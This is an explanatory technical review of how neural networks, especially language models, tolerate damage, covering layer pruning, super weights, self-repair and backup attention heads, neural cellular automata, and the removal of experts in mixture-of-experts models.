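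Specialisation can help a network learn and then become largely unnecessary in parts of the network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selectivity in a larger image network rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data and then fell in all but the last group of layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start reduced the network's final accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the last group of layers, which feed the final decision, throughout training, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones.

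In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), the same training method made networks less selective and raised their accuracy from 13.5% to 17% on images with ordinary kinds of corruption, with gains for all 15 types in the main network. But these networks were less robust to worst-case perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image that an attacker calculates from the network's own weights to cause a mistake.

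The likely reason is that neurons in a less selective network respond more consistently to small changes in the input. Random corruption rarely pushes them all in a harmful direction, but an attacker can find that direction and push many of them along it at once. Training against worst-case attacks also made networks more selective, while a method that improved robustness to ordinary corruption made them less selective.

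Leavitt and Morcos caution that they studied only image classifiers. Their robustness tests also altered the inputs, not the networks, so the tests give no direct evidence about the effects of losing neurons. The closest evidence is the result for batch normalisation, but batch normalisation changes a good deal besides selectivity.

### Removing whole layers from language models

Each layer of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so the rest of the sum remains when a layer is removed. Engineers use this to make models smaller. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work removed 20–25% of a model's layers and kept more than 80% of its accuracy on classification tests, where the model only has to choose among given answers.

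How robust a model looks depends heavily on the test. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two models with about eight billion parameters each and scored them in several ways on the same general-knowledge questions. When they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed essential. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in its score.

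The damage was greatest in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, removing one layer from Qwen3-8B cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues then removed single attention heads from layer 35, one of the critical layers. Most removals had little effect, but a few cut accuracy by about 60 points each. Nothing later in the network compensated enough to prevent these large drops.

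Written answers are harder partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The model solves about 82% of problems. If damage reduces the probability to 0.90, it solves only about 35%, although accuracy on single steps falls by just eight points.

Accumulation is only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues gave damaged models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which have one-digit answers. Removing certain middle layers from a Llama model still sharply reduced its accuracy. In a longer problem, a damaged model set out the right calculation but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. Models that wrote code sometimes lost the ability to match brackets. Summaries of news articles, by contrast, mostly stayed good.

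These losses were hard to reverse. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from three models, then trained each pruned model on the intact model's answers to GSM8K's training problems. These conditions favoured recovery, because the training matched the test and could change every remaining weight.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, intact | Best accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
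| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Retraining restored a lot of the Llama model's performance, since it had scored only 0.9% immediately after the removal. With more general training data, the model recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification but only 63% on tasks that required written answers.

More training may close more of the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. It still did poorly at simple arithmetic, but its developers reported better results after several more stages of training. The experiments show that recovery takes a lot of training, but Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that it is impossible.

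### When one weight matters more than thousands

A single weight can be essential to a large model. This is much more surprising than some layers being essential, since a layer holds hundreds of millions of weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's about seven billion weights to zero. The model's perplexity on one standard text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy over seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

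Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined had between one and three, and none had more than six. The weights are in the down projection, the last step of an MLP, usually in an early layer. The down projection writes the MLP's result back to the residual stream.

The super weight multiplies an unusually large value inside the MLP, producing an enormous one that enters the residual stream and stays the same size through all later layers. One effect is to lower the probabilities of very common words. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous value without restoring the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

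The residual stream therefore both helps and harms fault tolerance. It lets a model survive the loss of many layers, but it also carries one early signal to every later layer, and the model can come to depend on that signal.

Super weights also show that class selectivity misses part of what makes a component specialised. A network can often do without a neuron that responds to an identifiable subject, but nothing else in the model can replace a super weight, even though its effect extends to almost any text. Super weights are therefore much more specialised than selective neurons by the standard that matters for fault tolerance, which is how hard a component is to replace.

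Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In five models, they zeroed weights that Yu and colleagues had already identified. For the other five, which had no such list, they chose the two largest weights in the relevant layers.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
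|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Known super weights | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Known super weights | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Known super weights | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | Known super weights | 1 | 8.08 | Too large to compute |
| Llama-3-8B | Known super weights | 3 | 7.44 | Too large to compute |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Size alone | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size alone | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
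| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Size alone | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |

The remaining two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were also unaffected. This may not mean that some models have no super weights, because the two groups differ in search method as well as in model. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running a prompt through the model and looking for spikes in the values that enter and leave each down projection. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's row and column. A large weight that rarely receives a large input may have very little effect.

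This also limits the use of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's guarantee, which depends on the largest weight in a network with one layer of neurons. In a deep model, one can tell little about a weight's effect from its size without also knowing the values it multiplies.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, give reason to doubt that the unaffected models are safe. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their activity changed. Then they switched off the top-ranked neurons one by one until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between three and 28 neurons in 21 models. It took four in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, which are close relatives of two models that had shown no effect when Subramanian and colleagues removed their largest weights. The 1B model's perplexity rose from 18 to about 1.6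 million.

The comparison suggests that the search by size missed the fragile points. It is not exact, because switching off a neuron removes more of the network than deleting a single weight, and instruction tuning changes a model somewhat.

A model can also fail suddenly after appearing to degrade gracefully. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while switching off its three critical neurons one by one. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after the first was switched off, 46% after the second, and 0.0005% after the third, when more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

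Which parts of a network are removed can matter more than how many. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examines models that combine a vision component with a language model. In one test with pictures of dogs, switching off 20,000 neurons in the vision component badly impaired the model's ability to recognise images, but perplexity only doubled, from 1.75 to 3.55. Switching off a few critical neurons in the language component destroyed both image recognition and the ability to produce language. Damage to the vision component stayed fairly contained because the components were separate, but all of the model's output still had to pass through the language component. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small set of experts is similarly critical in mixture-of-experts models.

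Super weights are hard to adjust and dangerous to remove. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights at super-weight positions and froze the rest, both OLMo models fell to random guessing on a four-choice science test. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B improved its score from 61% to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. A super weight seems to work only in combination with the weights around it, so training it alone is unlikely to repair a fault.

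### Why random tests miss the fragile points

A model can be very tolerant of damage on average and still be extremely fragile in a few places, because those places barely affect the average. If two of a model's seven billion weights are critical, a tester who zeroes 1,000 weights at random has about a one in 3.5 million chance of hitting either. For a 95% chance of hitting at least one, the tester would have to zero about 78% of the weights, which would presumably ruin the model anyway.

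Testing weights one at a time does little to rule out critical weights, meaning those whose removal alone makes the model fail. Suppose a tester zeroes a million randomly chosen weights, restoring each before trying the next, and the model never fails. Zero failures in n trials gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is three critical weights per million. In a model with 7 billion weights, that limit still allows for up to 21,000 critical ones.

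Whether critical weights matter in practice depends on what causes the damage. If weights drop to zero at random, critical ones are rarely hit, and the average result is a fair guide to the risk for one machine. But the average doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do with access to the weights and a method for finding the critical ones. It also doesn't cover random bit errors, which can turn an ordinary weight into a huge one instead of removing it.

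A better test would combine random removal with a search for the worst case. The search should follow large signals through the model, since size alone failed in five models. It should also remove parts in groups, since the effect of removing two neurons may not predict the effect of removing a third as well. The tester should also examine written output, because test scores can understate the damage. Without its two super weights, OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on the science test, down from 73.3%, although its perplexity rose more than four-thousandfold.

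Critical weights are easy to protect once a search has found them. When Yu and colleagues compressed models by rounding their numbers, they kept the super weights and the enormous values exact, which noticeably improved the quality of the compressed models. An operator could also store spare copies of a handful of weights and check them regularly, using almost no extra memory or computation. This would guard against corruption of those weights in memory, but not against a processor that multiplies them incorrectly or corruption of critical weights that the search missed.

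## Whether language models repair themselves after damage

Removing a single attention head usually does a language model little harm. Often the head contributed little, but sometimes later components compensate for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the head's contribution separately from the drop in performance after its removal.

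### Measuring the compensation

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The logits are computed from the residual stream, so each component that adds to the stream also adds an identifiable amount, called its direct effect, to each token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, began by recording a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then ran the model again but swapped in the head's output from an unrelated text, which removed its useful contribution. Finally they computed

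self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Comparing each later component's direct effect with and without the head shows where that 0.3 comes from. Self-repair can also be negative, when later components relied on the head and do worse without it.

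This method measures only what a component adds directly to the answer. Early layers mostly prepare information for later ones, so removing an early layer can do great harm even if its direct effect is almost zero. The evidence for self-repair therefore comes mainly from the middle and later layers.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers one at a time. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

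The MLPs in late layers also responded to the ablation, lowering the logit of the leading token less than they did in the intact model. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads and ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an openly available model, on a million tokens of its training data, and also tested other model families. The models showed some self-repair after the ablation of many later heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, a large direct effect did not reliably mean a large loss. Occasionally the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

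Some of the compensation came from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the smaller divisor enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It also enlarges the wrong tokens' logits, and it restores none of the information the head carried.

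Another source of self-repair was what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Some neurons lower the logit of whatever token earlier components have boosted. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes the signal that the neuron responds to, so the neuron stops subtracting and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a Pythia model, though, the strongest compensating neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

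### Backup heads that ordinary ablation misses

The remaining mechanism is closer to a backup in the usual sense. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, found three "name-mover" attention heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads that can do similar work.

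In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one. Ablating all three name movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because they do little while the name movers work. Gong and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Single ablation scored 0.60, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Their own method scored 0.94. It ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is without the name movers.

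Two controls make this result convincing. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. Conditioning on those sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the method was not just picking out heads that respond to any damage. They also removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs to stop those heads from compensating. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead, though the random result varied widely.

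The method worked less well beyond this well-mapped example. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, its scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

A tester who removes one component at a time can therefore underestimate how much the name movers and their backups matter. In GPT-2 small, removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

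### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only reveals how they respond. On this view, the components are not idle spares that switch on after a failure, as the word "backup" suggests.

They asked four models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They moved the core's activity in steps from its normal value towards its value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting the core.

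They describe each step by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core is intact, at 0 it carries no signal about truth, and at −1 its signal is reversed. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict at each dose. This contribution, E, approximately followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own was −0.39 and γ was −0.40. Its contribution was therefore

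- −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79 with the core intact;
- −0.39 with the core's signal removed;
- −0.39 + 0.40 = 0.01 with the signal reversed.

This neuron followed the same rule throughout. It pushed against the right verdict in the intact model, and pushed less as the core weakened. An ordinary ablation that removed the signal would show the neuron's contribution rising by 0.40, which could be mistaken for repair.

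Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two had negative slopes, as the Mistral neuron did, and the researchers call these components counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and weakened along with the core, which made the loss worse.

The argument that nothing switches on depends on the shape of the response. A component that switches on should stay level until the core's signal falls below some point and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three doses and used them to predict the responses at two doses in between. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. A gentle curve predicted the same points better, so the evidence supports a smooth response more strongly than an exactly straight one. Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off and the law no longer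 held.

In the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights, including five documented backup heads. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, but the two studies differ more in how they describe these heads than in what the heads do. A component can respond linearly to the core's signal and still look idle. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, it contributes nothing with the core intact and 0.1 when the core's signal is gone. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' contribution grew gradually as they removed more name movers.

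The dose law may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. A standard ablation sets a component to zero or to an average value, so the dose differs between prompts. But the main experiments cover only one-word verdicts, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth. It is unknown whether the law holds for long written answers.

### Larger models repaired less

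If much of self-repair happens because opposing heads ease off after damage, a model with less opposition should repair itself less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this on the name task in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Much of the opposition in this task comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a name that earlier heads have copied. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two such heads in GPT-2 small normally attend mainly to the copied name, but attend about equally to both names once the name movers' signal is gone.

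Gupta and colleagues split the effect of damage into parts:

loss in the output = direct loss − released suppression − backup response − normalisation.

They then ablated enough name-copying heads in each model to cause a direct loss of about 0.8 logits and measured how much of that loss reached the output.

| Parameters | Direct loss | Loss in the output | Share reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|
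| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The negative figures mean the three smallest models favoured the right name slightly more after the damage. The three largest lost more than half of the ablated heads' contribution.

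Suppression explains part of the difference. In the smallest model, the copy-suppression heads cancelled an amount equal to about 25% of the final margin, compared with 5% in the largest. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name also tended to become too strong partway through the network and then weaken in later layers. In the two largest, it was strongest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models are more specialised in forming the answer, so they need less correction afterwards. If so, the small models' excess preference and its later suppression served as unintentional redundancy.

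The largest model still had useful backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped its 34 main backup heads from responding, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head played the same role. Other heads in the largest model may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the help, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

This is fairly direct evidence that self-repair can weaken as models grow. The trend also appeared in another model family, OPT, and when Gupta and colleagues damaged heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers. But they tested only one narrow task, and the link to specialisation is a hypothesis. They observed that suppression and the surplus tended to develop together during training, but didn't change either one to test its effect on the other. The larger models could also still do the task after damage. The 12-billion-parameter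 model lost 0.58 of its normal margin of about 4.3.

### Why an untrained-for ability exists

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect surprising because a model in normal use never has a layer ablated, so using parameters for backups seems wasteful. Chinchilla showed the effect despite being trained without dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts and which earlier researchers had credited for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that a process they call "natural dropout" is responsible, in which training steps may occasionally break a component, so that a network with backups learns better.

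Rushing and Nanda lean towards seeing self-repair as a by-product. The repair from normalisation certainly is one, since the division serves another purpose and happens to offset losses. For backup heads, they propose that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. If one head fails to copy the name, the signal that the name needs copying remains, and a later head can act on it. In support, they found that some heads did less when given their own output as an extra input, and that backup heads started copying names when given the input that name movers normally receive. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups, so this account cannot cover the whole network.

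Ordinary training can also strengthen self-repair without rewarding it directly. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), further training on the name task increased the self-repair of one name-mover head. The study proposes dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes, but does not test either.

Models can also recover from damaged inputs without being trained to. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The models could often still predict the next number, though accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupt. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, accuracy did not fall that far until 90% were corrupt, with no measurable loss on clean sequences. The study tested robustness to bad inputs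 rather than to lost components, but it illustrates how much weaker an ability can be when models aren't trained for it.

### Retraining a damaged model

Unlike self-repair, retraining changes the surviving weights and is meant to restore performance. In the experiments on removing layers, it worked better for multiple-choice questions than for writing out mathematics.

How well a pruned model recovers depends heavily on the source of its training data. In the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, one pruned Llama model recovered about 26 percentage points more of its original classification performance when it trained on the intact model's answers than on the answers in a public dataset. Much of the recovery therefore depended on an undamaged copy. That is reasonable when an engineer prunes a model on purpose to make it cheaper to run, but after an accidental fault, an operator with an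 intact copy could reload it instead.

A drop in a model's score can also exaggerate how much ability it has lost. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines pruned models that write out long reasoning before answering. Under moderate pruning, many reached the correct answer but then repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. The researchers compared the models' internal states when they stopped properly and when they looped, then shifted the states towards stopping. This recovered some of the lost accuracy without retraining. The tests covered mathematics and code in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Looping can't explain every loss from pruning, since Shrestha and colleagues found arithmetic errors even when the answer was a single token.

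### Systems trained to regrow

Neural cellular automata come closer to biological regeneration. They are grids of cells in which every cell uses the same small neural network to repeatedly update its state from its neighbours' states. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Levin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that learns to grow a chosen picture from a single cell and to regrow missing parts.

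According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Mordvintsev had not set out to make his first patterns regenerate. The later training method deliberately trains for regeneration. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) describes a training process that keeps a pool of patterns the system has already grown, erases random circles from some of them, and rewards the rule for restoring the target picture. In that study, the trained system could grow a pattern of about 500 cells in roughly 50 steps and rebuild it after local damage.

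Regrowth that was not trained for may become less reliable as one system takes on more tasks. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), an automaton that produced one texture could repair it after training with a pool alone, without damage. One that produced several textures tended to fill the damaged area with patches of the wrong textures, and repaired the area properly only after training that included damage.

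Training a system to respond to one kind of damage can also help it handle conditions it was not trained on. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), cells learned to identify the direction in which part of a shape was missing. The system could then rebuild almost all of the shapes from only a few cells, although it had never started that way in training.

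Every surviving cell in an automaton still has the complete rule for growing the picture, much as animal cells each carry the whole genome. Ablating part of a language model would be equivalent to damaging the network that all the cells share, which would be a common cause of failure across the whole grid.

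## Specialised experts inside one model: what happens when some are removed

The cells of a cellular automaton all share one small network, whereas each expert in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has its own weights and processes only some of the tokens. MoE models are therefore the most direct test of whether specialisation makes a network less fault-tolerant.

Most experts studied so far can be removed with little effect on performance, but some models depend almost completely on a very small number of them. Those few experts do not specialise in any subject.

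### How training shapes the experts

A router with no guidance tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest unused. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, which adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. A common version is

penalty = α × E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E),

where E is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, P is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 32 experts and perfectly even use, the penalty equals α. If one expert receives everything, it is 32 times higher.

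Load balancing keeps every expert in use, but it can also make the experts alike. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that it spreads similar tokens over several experts, which then learn the same things. They used a different penalty, which trains the router to route similar tokens in similar ways. Their larger model, with about three billion parameters, needed 36% fewer training tokens to reach the same accuracy, and its experts' outputs overlapped less.

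That is a clear gain in efficiency, but it could reduce fault tolerance, since the overlap that wastes capacity might also let one expert replace another. Omi and colleagues chose not to run removal tests, so their results don't show whether the less similar experts were also harder to replace.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token alongside those the router picks. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, Qwen1.5-MoE, which normally combines its shared expert with four routed ones. They gave it factual prompts and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most likely next tokens.

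The model succeeded 85% of the time with all its usual experts, 3% with only the shared expert, and never with only the router's first choice. With those two together, it succeeded 82% of the time. With the shared expert and the router's second choice, it succeeded only 4% of the time, although the second choice also has a smaller weight in the sum.

The shared expert and the expert the router ranked first seem to have different functions, and neither could replace the other. The spare capacity was in the three lower-ranked experts, which together added only three percentage points. These figures fit poorly with Li and colleagues' description of shared experts as a source of redundancy that protects a model when routed experts fail.

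### Two ways to measure specialisation

To measure overlap, Omi and colleagues ran all the experts on the same tokens and calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of output vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all pairs was as low as 0.0241 with ordinary load balancing and 0.0028 with the new penalty. Both averages are close to zero, so even the supposedly redundant experts had little in common by this measure.

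Knockout cost is more relevant to fault tolerance. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) define it as the rise in a model's loss when they set one expert's output to zero. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats, so removing an expert with a knockout cost of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

The two measures can disagree. An expert's outputs may be unlike any other's, yet removing it may barely affect the model's performance, because the outputs are small or later layers make little use of them. Like other single ablations, removing one expert at a time can also understate the importance of experts that can compensate for each other's removal.

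### Removing experts at one token

OLMoE is an open model with 16 layers, each with 64 experts, eight of which process each token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the highest-weighted of the eight active experts in one layer at one position in a text, then the top two, and so on up to seven. They measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, averaged over 500 positions.

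In layers 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats, which increases perplexity by under 9%. The last layer, layer 15, was much more sensitive. Removing two experts there raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which increases perplexity by about half.

The result for the early layers doesn't show that OLMoE could lose seven-eighths of its experts, because the other 15 layers were intact, and so was the same layer at every other position in the text.

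The result also doesn't show that the remaining expert took over the work of the other seven. An early expert may be easy to lose simply because it contributes little at any one token. Removing a single expert shifted the residual stream about 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. But small contributions can't be the full explanation, because the shifts grew about as much in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the last layer showed no comparable link between an expert's weight and its importance.

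Engineers who want to shrink a model often assume that its busiest experts are the most important. Engmann and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with four statistics: how often the router picks an expert, the average weight it gives the expert, the size of the expert's output, and how much that output varies. At each of 200 positions, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, separately removed the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage.

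None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage, in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its direction varied between layers. The only reliable predictor was the weight the router gave an expert for a given token, and only in OLMoE's last layer. The tests were too small to rule out weak effects, but they give little support to the idea that heavily used experts are the important ones.

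### Removing experts permanently

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods work on such models because almost any choice of experts to remove is harmless in the early layers. That may hold for light pruning, but not when engineers remove a large share of the experts.

In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) permanently removed up to half the experts in every layer of three large models. When an expert was missing, the router used the next one on its list, so each token still got its full number of experts. The router therefore acts as the dispatcher that a pool of generalists needs, provided that the missing experts are marked as unavailable.

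The HOPE method first runs the model on sample text and records how much each expert contributes and which experts contribute together. It then looks for the set of experts to remove that has the smallest combined contribution, including a term for each pair. Suppose experts A and B each score 1 and expert C scores 1.2. A and B often work on the same tokens, so removing both adds 1.8. A method that ranks experts separately would remove A and B, for a total of 3.8, although removing A and C would give a total of only 2.2.

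The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with half its experts removed. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| How they chose the experts | Sample text | GSM8K | MMLU | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 92.2 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| HOPE | Software agents at work | 91.9 | 42.6 | 53.0 |
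| Least used | Software agents at work | 2.0 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| HOPE | Coding exercises | 94.2 | 29.8 | 48.0 |
| Least used | Coding exercises | 80.1 | 24.1 | 33.7 |

Removing half the model's experts either had no meaningful effect on its performance in school mathematics or made it fail almost completely, depending on which half was removed. The mathematics results alone understate the damage, because performance on general knowledge fell considerably even with the better method.

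Removing the least-used experts lowered GSM8K scores far more when usage was measured on sample text from software agents. Some experts rarely used on that text were probably important for word problems, so low usage does not necessarily mean an expert can be removed safely.

The pairwise terms seem to matter less than measuring experts' contributions at all. REAP, an older method that scores each expert separately by its weighted output, reached 89.7 on GSM8K with the software-agent text. HOPE's advantage over REAP was clearer in long agentic coding tasks, where it led by up to 6.1 percentage points at the higher pruning rates.

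Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, removed many different sets of experts from Mixtral-8x7B, which has 256. They used the results to estimate each expert's Shapley value, its average contribution across all possible combinations of intact and missing experts. This method gives partial credit to experts that can substitute for each other.

Researchers ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then tested the model on GSM8K, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 least useful experts, over a quarter of the total, reduced accuracy by only 14%. Removing the 40 most useful reduced it to zero. Removing the single least useful expert slightly improved the score, which suggests that the router sometimes picks an expert that lowers accuracy.

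Dixit and colleagues also found that experts specialised by subject only in later layers, where different experts mattered for each kind of task. In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities.

Li and colleagues blocked the ten most important experts for each of several kinds of fact and found that performance depended somewhat on particular experts. They scored each prompt 1 if the right answer ranked first, one half if it ranked second, and so on, then averaged the scores.

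| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, before and after | OLMoE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
| Country's capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 |
| Country's language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 |
| Class of object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 |

(The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, apparently by mistaking the remaining score of 0.76 for the size of the drop, which was 24%.)

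Qwen1.5-MoE held up better on everything except capitals. Li and colleagues attribute this to its greater depth and its shared expert, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell. In both models, even blocking the ten most important experts for a subject usually weakened the model's knowledge of it without destroying it, which is fairly graceful degradation.

### The experts a model cannot lose

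*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a much more severe dependence on a few experts. The study compared skipping these experts whenever the router selected them with skipping an equal number of random experts.

| Model | Experts removed | Average score, intact | After removing super experts | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
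| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
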